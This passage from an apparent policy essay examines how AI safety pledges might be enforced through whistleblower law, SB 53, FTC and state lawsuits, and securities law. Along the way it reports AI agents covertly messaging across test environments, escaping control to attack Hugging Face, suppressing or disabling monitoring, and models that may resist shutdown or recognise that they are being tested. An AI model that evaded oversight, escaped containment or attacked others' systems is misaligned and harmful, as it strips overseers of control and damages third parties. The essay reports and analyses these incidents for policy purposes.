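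Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give anyone who files a report monthly updates and tell their officers and directors about these reports at least once a quarter. An engineer can therefore get a complaint past her manager without going to the press. If the directors then do nothing, a court may later see that they knew about the complaint.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. The final version dropped the contractors and unpaid advisers included in an earlier draft, although developers often hire outside specialists to test their models. It also excludes an engineer who allocates chips and notices that the safety team isn't getting its share. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can act on them,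 but not reports to journalists.

California's general whistleblower law partly fills the gap, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government or a supervisor. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so breaking a promise in one of them can be a violation. But failing to provide promised computing power or to honor the White House accord isn't illegal in itself, so an engineer who allocates chips would have little protection if she reported a shortfall.

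The AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would go further by covering contractors as well as employees and protecting reports of a serious danger to the public even if the company had broken no law. Companies couldn't make staff sign these rights away. The bill would answer the main complaint in the Right to Warn letter, though an employee would still have to show that the broken pledge was dangerous.

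### The odds that somebody talks

Suppose 200 people know that a company has broken a pledge, and each independently has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay silent for a year is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance of exposure is about 63% in one year and about 95% over three. In the repeated game with a patience of 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of detection each year was enough to sustain restraint, so leaks at this rate would more than suffice.

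Colleagues don't decide independently whether to talk, because they share a culture, a legal department and a share price. If nobody at nine companies in ten would ever talk, and each person at the tenth has a 5% chance of doing so, the average chance per person is still 0.5%, but the chance of exposure at a company picked at random falls to 10%. Outsiders may not know which company has the people who are willing to talk.

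Some employees who see part of a breach won't realise it is one. One engineer might know that a training run has started, while another knows that a safety test failed. Only someone who knows both facts and remembers the pledge would recognise the breach. A company can divide information this way deliberately, but security rules meant to protect model weights will also do so.

Loyalty and money make each person less likely to talk. An employee may believe that a leak would help a less careful rival, or may own millions of dollars in shares that would lose value. Shares discourage leaks less once a company is listed and staff can sell them. The table shows the yearly chance of exposure by the number of people who understand the breach.

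| People who understand the breach | Each has a 0.5% chance of talking | Each has a 0.1% chance of talking |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 63% | 18% |
| 50 | 22% | 5% |
| 20 | 10% | 2% |

Whether a pledge binds could depend on where a company falls between 2% and 63%, and nobody has measured this for frontier developers. The months before the Hugging Face attack suggest that compartmentalization matters. In May 2026, according to Not For Private Gain, an OpenAI team noticed that agents in separate test environments were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but didn't understand the significance. In late June, responders linked suspicious activity to a test of the agents and advised that stopping it wasn't necessary. The public learned of the problem only after Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack in July.

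A 2010 study of whistleblowing in corporate fraud gives a rough check on these figures. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds and identified who had brought each one to light. Employees exposed the largest share, 17%, followed by the media and regulators outside the financial markets with 13% each, auditors with 10% and the SEC with 7%. People with no formal duty to police company accounts therefore exposed many of the frauds, which is encouraging for pledges that have no official inspector.

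But these are shares of the frauds that came to light. The same researchers later estimated that at most a third of frauds do, which would mean that employees expose no more than about 6% of all frauds. If 20 people know of a typical fraud and it lasts two years, each of them would have about a 0.15% chance of talking per year, much closer to the figures in the right-hand column of the table than to those in the left. Employees' true role may be larger, because some of them talk to the journalists who get the credit.

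The study also suggests why so few employees speak up. Of those whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Part of the evidence that money encourages informants comes from health care, where employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Insiders in health care who prove that a company cheated the government can collect part of the money recovered. SB 53 lets safety researchers sue if their employers retaliate, but it doesn't pay them for coming forward.

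## Disclosure statutes and consumer protection law

An employee who reports a broken safety pledge needs someone with the power to act on it. Consumer protection law bars companies from misleading people, so a regulator can sometimes treat the pledge as a false statement. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring the largest AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

### How a privacy policy became enforceable

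In the 1990s no general US law governed what websites did with their visitors' data, but many sites published privacy policies anyway. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforced these policies through its general power to stop deceptive business practices. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of passing on users' information after promising not to, and the company settled.

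Under the FTC's test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so a company can break the law just by failing to do what its policy says.

By 2014 the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog had counted more than 170 FTC privacy cases, nearly all of which ended in settlements. Many settlements put the company under a 20-year order, which turned a promise nobody had checked into a duty that outside assessors checked regularly. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking such an order, about 9% of its revenue the year before.

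There is some evidence that these cases changed what companies did. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed privacy officers at large companies around 2010, and many credited the FTC and state laws that required companies to disclose data breaches. These officers owed their influence to the threat of enforcement, so they may have overrated its effect, but they had also seen how their companies made decisions.

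The FTC's enforcement powers have serious gaps. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deception. Snapchat paid nothing in 2014 when it settled claims that it had misled users about disappearing messages. In 2021 the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering money for consumers.

Outside assessments have not reliably caught breaches. In 2017 Facebook's assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reported that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The next year newspapers revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of users, and one of their main sources was a former Cambridge Analytica employee. This is a discouraging precedent for the White House accord, whose auditors will also assess controls that a company designed for itself.

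Companies could also avoid trouble by promising less. A privacy policy that reserves the right to share data with unnamed "partners" is hard to break. The FTC did limit retroactive revisions. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, of applying a revised privacy policy to data it had collected under the old one. Customers had handed over that data because they believed the earlier promise, but they rarely hand over anything similar because of a safety pledge.

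The law on deception is harder to apply to AI pledges than to privacy policies, because a privacy policy mostly describes what a company already does. A developer that sincerely promises to pause and later changes its mind hasn't lied. The FTC would have to show that the developer never meant to keep its promise, or later falsely claimed to be keeping it. The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect consumers' decisions, and few people choose a chatbot because of how many chips its maker devotes to safety research.

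### What SB 53 adds

SB 53 removes much of this difficulty because failing to follow a published framework is itself a violation. The law firm Jenner & Block's summary, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, calls it the country's first law regulating frontier developers. Its main duties apply to large developers, which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only very large training runs reach that computing threshold.

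California law requires large AI developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer sets danger thresholds, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it handles the risks of using models internally. The law mostly leaves the framework's content to the developer. For example, the developer must explain how it decides that a model is too dangerous, but the law doesn't specify a threshold.

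The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a testing team mistakenly told an executive that the company had finished its tests, and she announced this publicly, the exemption would probably protect the company. It would be much less likely to apply if she had made the announcement without asking the team because she suspected the tests were unfinished.

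This exemption covers only statements. A company that breaks its framework violates a separate duty, even if it sincerely believed that it was complying.

Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state attorney general can sue to collect it. A leading developer could gain far more than that from a breach, as calculated earlier. Some executives may worry more about having to hand over documents and testify than about the fine.

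The law treats the three pledges described earlier differently. The duty to follow a framework covers OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute only if the company writes the pledge into its framework. It covers a promise not to train or release a model without safeguards if the framework includes that promise. Developers must address the security of model weights, but they may redact details that would help a thief. If they do, they must keep the full text for five years, so investigators can compare it with what staff did.

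Developers also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal models, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The definition of such an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A serious attack on another company's computers might therefore not have to be reported if nobody was hurt. (SB 53's protections for whistleblowers make some further disclosures possible.)

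### Rewriting the framework

A developer can change its framework at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification, so a company could apparently cite its competitors' weaker rules.

The 30-day period could let a developer relax a rule on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and tell the public about the new rule on 31 March. It is unclear whether a court would hold the company to the old text until it published the new one. Either way, the company could be making a false statement if it told customers in the meantime that it was following the published framework.

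Even so, the rule makes quietly ignoring a pledge less attractive, because a company that does so now risks a fine and a lawsuit, and it can avoid both by publicly revising the pledge. The law should therefore lead to more revisions and fewer hidden breaches, though Anthropic's experience with its pause pledge suggests that a company can easily withstand criticism of a revision.

Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The duty to follow a framework doesn't obviously extend to everything in the voluntary policy, although a false statement about either could still cause legal trouble. A promise like Anthropic's that it "would strongly consider pausing" would be hard to break in either document.

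### Other laws on disclosure

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also makes large developers publish safety frameworks. It gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows a higher fine for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with frontier developers. The EU's AI Act is stricter in that the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which is much closer to inspection than anything in SB 53.

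| Law | What can lead to a penalty | Who can seek it | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Deceiving consumers | FTC | Usually nothing for a first offence, then fines for breaking an order |
| SB 53 | Breaking a framework, false statements, missing reports | California's attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar failures | New York's attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
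| EU AI Act | Breaking the Act's duties, misleading the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |

Some developers dispute that a state can make them publish such information. Another California law, AB 2013, requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block it. According to LawAI, a research institute, xAI argues that its datasets are trade secrets, so forcing it to describe them takes its property without payment. A court refused to suspend the law, and xAI appealed. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports the state's reply that the law only requires sellers to give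 customers facts that help them choose a product.

A victory for xAI could encourage a challenge to SB 53, though the trade secret argument would be weaker because SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets. AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so LawAI expects the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, an older and much broader statute.

### A disputed rule in OpenAI's framework

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had tracked the Seoul promises, accused OpenAI of violating it. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to launch with a "High" rating for hacking ability. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required additional safeguards at that level against misconduct by the model, such as deceiving staff or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

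OpenAI replied that its framework was worded ambiguously. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that had a High rating and could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could rule out that ability. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI may well have intended the meaning it claimed. But a company that writes its own rule and then interprets it after a release has an advantage, and ambiguity is easy to create. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but nobody knows whether they would read a safety framework the same way, because the case never reached a judge. If a court did, companies might write their frameworks more clearly or leave more out of them.

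In September 2026 The Midas Project made further allegations against OpenAI. No court or regulator is known to have upheld either set of allegations. The group can't sue under SB 53, so its complaints matter legally only if the attorney general acts on them.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the lawsuit as the first by a state over such attacks.

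California's decision to sue OpenAI is more striking given the money at stake for the state. California attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. But the state says OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak, and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped.

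An internal policy isn't a promise to the public, so breaking one isn't necessarily deceptive. The policy matters here mainly as evidence of whether the company's public statements were true. If OpenAI told customers that it supervised its tests constantly while its staff were ignoring the rules on supervision, that statement was misleading.

The state claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, partly through these assurances and partly by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. A statement only has to be likely to deceive the public to be fraudulent under that law. The state also claims public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the state's argument that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social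 value.

Only the part of the case about misleading statements tests whether the law can make a pledge binding, because OpenAI could be liable for a nuisance even if it had never promised anything. If the state won on nuisance alone, developers would have more reason to test models safely, but not to keep their pledges.

The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but doesn't list SB 53 as a separate claim. SB 53 could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff use violations of other laws to show that a business practice is unlawful. However, the case does not directly test SB 53's own penalties.

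The older Unfair Competition Law may have been easier to use than SB 53. SB 53's ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk and frameworks, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The older law also covers misleading claims about ordinary security. The attack on Hugging Face was serious, but it fell far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

Bonta is also seeking a much smaller penalty per violation, $2,500 from each defendant, than the $1 million that SB 53 allows. But courts can count many violations when a company misleads a large audience. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications. Nobody knows yet how a judge would count OpenAI's statements.

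The state also wants OpenAI to return money and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. A court order might matter more, because it would force OpenAI to put monitoring systems and secure test environments in place, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI has already promised to strengthen both, but under an order it would have to satisfy the court that it had carried out the measures, much as the FTC's settlements turned privacy promises into duties.

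OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI published after the attack, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying misconduct by agents. His point about other laboratories could help OpenAI argue that its testing was no more careless than the industry's, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misdescribed that testing to the public.

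These are untested allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

### What the state could find out

OpenAI says it realised that it had lost control of its agents only after the victim, Hugging Face, told it days later. An escape that harmed nobody outside the company might have stayed secret, or OpenAI might never have noticed it.

OpenAI has since told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these self-reported incidents are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure still shows how little outsiders knew. Hindustan Times reports that AI companies have disclosed other escapes weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

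*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered a subpoena with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta. Even if the state is right, a lawsuit gives Bonta further ways to demand records, and a judge can punish a company that refuses.

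The case may also discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, and a later research report on how hard capable models are to supervise. On 16 September OpenAI had promised to disclose such incidents "even when significance is uncertain", but its lawyers can now argue for disclosing less. Mandatory reporting could weaken that argument, because a company would also face a penalty for staying silent, but SB 53's narrow definition of an incident excludes many cases.

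### The federal inquiry and the Grok lawsuits

The FTC may now apply the approach it developed for privacy policies to AI safety. It confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. About two weeks later it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

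Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing a source who spoke to Axios, says the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. An investigator who suspected deception would ask for this combination to compare what the companies told customers with what happened. The source also said the FTC planned to question top executives. But the FTC has accused neither company of anything, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to a White House task force that seems more concerned with keeping the US industry ahead than with regulating it.

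States have been quicker to sue. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general announced a lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, alleging that they had concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users.

On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies over Grok, xAI's chatbot. Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that the states allege the companies avoided standard safeguards and so allowed users to create sexualised images of real people, including children. The company blamed users who broke its rules and said it had tightened Grok's protections during the year. According to Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'*, Virginia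 also alleges that the companies falsely claimed to have introduced and enforced safeguards, and is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation.

Both states relied heavily on journalists' investigations. Reporters could check the claims about Grok because anyone with an account could see its output, but they had no similar way to check whether OpenAI was watching its agents during internal tests.

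## Securities law and statements about safety

In the United States, investors who lose money on a company's shares can sue it for misleading them about safety, without waiting for a journalist or an attorney general to look into its claims. If a judge lets the case go forward, the investors' lawyers can demand internal records. A false claim about safety can therefore be expensive for the company even where no safety law covers it.

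### What investors have to prove

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, forbids false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities, such as shares. It also forbids leaving out facts when this makes a statement misleading. Suppose a developer says that outside specialists test every model before release, although it has stopped the tests. An investor suing under this rule has to prove that:

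- the statement was false or misleading when the company made it;
- it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have thought it important;
- the company knew it was false, or was reckless about whether it was true;
- the investor relied on it;
- the falsehood caused the investor's loss.

Intent is often the hardest of these to prove. Since 1995, investors have had to present facts that strongly suggest it before they can see any of the company's records. They often get those facts from former employees, so these lawsuits work best after an insider has disclosed information.

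The rule also covers private share sales. OpenAI is seeking up to $20 billion from investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The company could face a lawsuit if it misled them about its safeguards. For shares that trade on an exchange, courts usually presume that investors relied on public statements, because the market price reflects them. Private buyers have to show that they themselves relied on the statement.

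Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which applies to the registration statement for a public share sale, is much stricter on companies. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any connected with buying or selling securities | Those in a registration statement when it takes effect |
| Intent | Investors must prove knowledge or recklessness | Not needed against the company |
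| Reliance | Needed, though courts often presume it | Usually not needed |
| Cause of the loss | Investors must prove it was the falsehood | The company must prove it was something else |
| Final deadline for suing | Five years after the violation | Three years after the offering |

Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable under Section 11, but they have a defence if they investigated the company's claims with reasonable care. A bank's lawyers therefore have a reason to ask for proof that the safety tests took place. This is the closest securities law comes to an inspection, but the lawyers don't publish what they find, and they may deal with an unsupported claim by deleting it.

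In 1995 Congress also gave companies some protection for forward-looking statements, such as predictions and plans. A company generally isn't liable for such a statement if it adds meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that it knew the statement was false. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings or companies that don't yet file regular public reports. In those cases, a similar but narrower doctrine that judges had already developed can still protect a prediction accompanied by specific warnings.

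### Vague claims, opinions and half-truths

Much of what companies say about safety is too general to support a lawsuit. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued a health insurer after the government stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers for serious rule violations. Cigna had said that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules. The appeals court treated this as puffery and upheld the dismissal of the case. Cigna described its current practices, not future plans, but didn't specify which procedures it had or how well they worked.

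Securities law gives statements of opinion more protection than statements of fact. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were legal, and the government later sued it over some of them. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for the opinion. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. A developer that said it believed a model was safe without having tested it would be in much the same position.

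Saying nothing is safer still, at least under Rule 10b-5. Investors sued Macquarie Infrastructure for not warning them about a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, which threatened its storage business. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that a company can violate the part of the rule on misleading statements by telling a half-truth, but not by staying silent. A developer that never mentions outside testing is therefore hard to sue under this part of the rule. But a developer has probably told a half-truth if it announces that specialists tested its model and omits that they advised against releasing it. Section 11 is stricter because a registration statement must also include the facts that the SEC's rules require, whether or not the company has raised the subject.

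### Lawsuits after fatal accidents

Investors have had more success suing over specific statements. In April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Massey had published low injury rates and told investors that it put safety first. Investors sued, alleging that the rates were false and that the company had routinely broken safety rules to keep up production. A judge let the case proceed in 2012, and Massey's new owner later settled for $265 million.

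The Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the same month, killing 11 people. BP had described a new safety system for its operations, but investors alleged that it didn't cover rigs owned by contractors, such as Deepwater Horizon. A judge dismissed many of their claims but let some about the system proceed. In 2015 an appeals court refused to let people who had bought shares before the explosion sue as a group. The court didn't accept that all of them could claim the whole fall in the share price, because some might have bought even if they had known the true risk. Investors who bought after the explosion, when BP was understating how much oil was leaking, were allowed to sue together and settled for $175 million.

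In January 2019 a dam at a Brazilian mine owned by Vale collapsed and killed 270 people. The SEC sued, alleging that Vale had assured investors that all its dams were certified as stable while knowing that this one didn't meet international safety standards. According to the SEC, Vale's market value fell by more than $4 billion. Vale settled for $55.9 million.

These payments bear no relation to the number of deaths. In all three cases, the lawsuits came after an accident, although the alleged falsehoods predated it. The record therefore gives little reason to think that investors will discover a skipped safeguard before something goes wrong.

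### Exaggerated claims about AI

The SEC can sue over a misleading statement without showing that anybody relied on it or lost money, so it doesn't have to wait for an accident. It has used this power against "AI washing", the practice of exaggerating what a company does with AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle such charges. Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in AI models that picked investments.

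In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, a listed company, had misled investors about a system for taking drive-through orders. Presto said the system removed the need for human order-takers, but most orders still needed human help. Presto paid no penalty. Three months later the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a private start-up, of raising more than $42 million with claims that its app completed purchases automatically. They alleged that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere had been completing the purchases by hand.

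These cases concern claims about ability rather than safety, but a claim that software monitors every AI agent could be false in the same way. In a case closer to safety, shareholders sued Tesla in August 2025, alleging that it had exaggerated how well its driverless taxi technology worked and hidden a significant risk that the cars would drive dangerously. A judge had dismissed an earlier suit over Tesla's driver-assistance software in 2024. No court is known to have ruled on an investor's claim that a frontier developer misdescribed its safety policy.

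### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October and amended on 2 November, is the first from a company whose main business is building frontier models and whose public identity depends so heavily on safety. Both covers carry the standard notice that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents. Investors can sue under Section 11 only over the version that took effect, so they couldn't use it to sue over a promise cut from an earlier draft.

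Anthropic's IPO raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports a price of $83 a share for about 980 million shares, which began trading on 19 November. OpenAI has postponed its own offering to the first half of 2027. It has no known public registration statement, though a company can submit a draft to the SEC confidentially.

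Anthropic could now have to pay far more for a false safety claim than the $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. If a false statement in the registration document caused its shares to fell from the $83 offering price to $60, investors could claim up to $23 on each of the 980 million shares under Section 11, or about $22.5 billion. Section 11 doesn't cover losses above the offering price, so somebody who paid $111.50 on the first morning and sold at $90 would get nothing.

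Many investors who bought on the exchange may be unable to sue under Section 11, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that they must show their shares came from the registered offering. Companies usually stop existing shareholders from selling for six months, so during that time every share on the market comes from the offering. But The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Once those shares have mixed with shares from the offering, a buyer may have no way to tell which kind they own.

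Anthropic makes few firm promises about safety in the filing. On the cover, it describes its structure as consistent with its "commitment" to safety and responsibility. A court would almost certainly call that puffery, along with the founders' description of the company as "deeply values-driven", quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it may fail to recognise abilities it should restrict.

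The company also keeps considerable freedom to change course. Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models inherent to staying at the frontier (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). Its safety policy is a separate document that it can rewrite, as it did when it dropped its pledge to pause. The latest known version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), was less than four months old when the company filed. A later rewrite wouldn't make an accurate description of that version false.

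After Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This promise is stronger than the one Mowshowitz found in the filing, but it isn't part of the registration statement, and Anthropic decides for itself when it is confident.

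### Ninety pages of warnings

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the whole filing is 335 pages long. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 pages to list its own risks earlier in the year. Anthropic warns that models may resist being shut down, and that new ones may arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. It also says that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe. In the draft, it admitted that its models may be aware of being tested, which significantly limits its ability to judge whether they are safe.

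These warnings weaken any promise about results, because an investor who was told that the safeguards might fail can hardly claim to have been assured that they would work. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) notes that the phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the prospectus, yet Anthropic says it can't assure investors that it will achieve that purpose.

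A warning about the future doesn't excuse a false statement about the present. If a company says it has a safeguard that it has switched off, adding that safeguards sometimes fail gives it little protection. A warning can also be misleading. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook for warning that others might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica already had. Anthropic seems to have drafted its own warning to avoid this problem. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

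The warnings might even make it easier for Anthropic to keep a promise that reduces its profits. If it delays a model, shareholders who learned before they bought that its directors must weigh the public interest against profits would struggle to claim that they were deceived.

Securities laws do little for anyone who doesn't own shares. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic counts the harm AI may do as a cost to itself and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. He wants it to publish a separate statement of risks to the public. He also points out that Anthropic lists its own openness about AI's dangers as a risk, because others may use its statements against it in court. If its lawyers take that risk seriously, Anthropic may say less about those dangers in future.

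### When skipping a safeguard pays

Suppose a listed developer has 10 billion shares worth $100 each. It tells investors that outside specialists test every model for dangerous abilities before release. It then secretly drops the tests to beat a rival, which earns it an extra $20 billion, or $2 a share. Without the tests, the chance of a serious accident rises from 1% to 4%. An accident would knock $40 off the share price, so the added risk costs shareholders an expected $1.20 a share (3% of $40).

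On average, shareholders are 80 cents a share better off. An investor who discovered the secret might want to buy more, so the share price needn't fall if the secret leaks, but it does fall when the accident happens.

Suppose investors bought 1 billion shares while the false claim stood. After the accident, they might ask for the whole $40 a share, or $40 billion. The company would reply that the lie hadn't made them overpay, because they would have paid more if they had known about the skipped tests. If the court agreed, it might award them little or nothing. Even if it awarded the full $40 billion, a 4% chance of paying it would cost the company $1.6 billion on average, against a gain of $8 billion.

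If the accident also does $500 billion of harm to people who own no shares, skipping the tests adds $15 billion to the expected harm, nearly twice what the company gains, but investors can't claim damages for that harm. Some victims could bring other kinds of lawsuit, if the company had enough left to pay them. Securities law therefore best deters breaches that hurt shareholders, which a company that serves its shareholders already has a reason to avoid.

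Safety claims can still matter to investors. Anthropic's shares jumped on news of its November delay, and a plaintiff could cite that as evidence that investors care how carefully the company proceeds. Executives may also fear the SEC, prosecutors and questioning under oath more than damages that the company or its insurer would pay.

### Present practice and future plans

The developer in the example would have been safer if it had said only that outside specialists *would* test every model. As in an FTC case, a sincere promise doesn't become false when the company later breaks it, and the managers could say that competition had changed their minds. By contrast, if the company claims that the tests are taking place, a court can check that claim against its records from the time.

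A listed company also has to file reports every quarter, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify that, as far as they know, the reports contain no material falsehoods. If the company repeats the claim about testing, it has to keep testing or risk making a new false statement each time. This helps staff defend the tests, because someone has to confirm the claim before the executives sign. The company can still drop both the tests and the claim. Readers who compare the reports may notice, but under Rule 10b-5 the company usually has no duty to explain the omission.

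Now that Anthropic files such reports, the protection for forward-looking statements will generally cover what it says about its plans too. A promise to slow down made in its next annual report will usually be harder to enforce than the same promise would have been in the registration statement.

Companies' statements about computing power show how much wording matters. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. If Anthropic had defined safety work, its records should show whether that figure was wrong. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20% was about the future, while its later claim to have committed at least that share to safety was about the present. To challenge the later claim, an investor would still have to establish what "safety" included, and then show a loss from chips that went to more profitable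 work.
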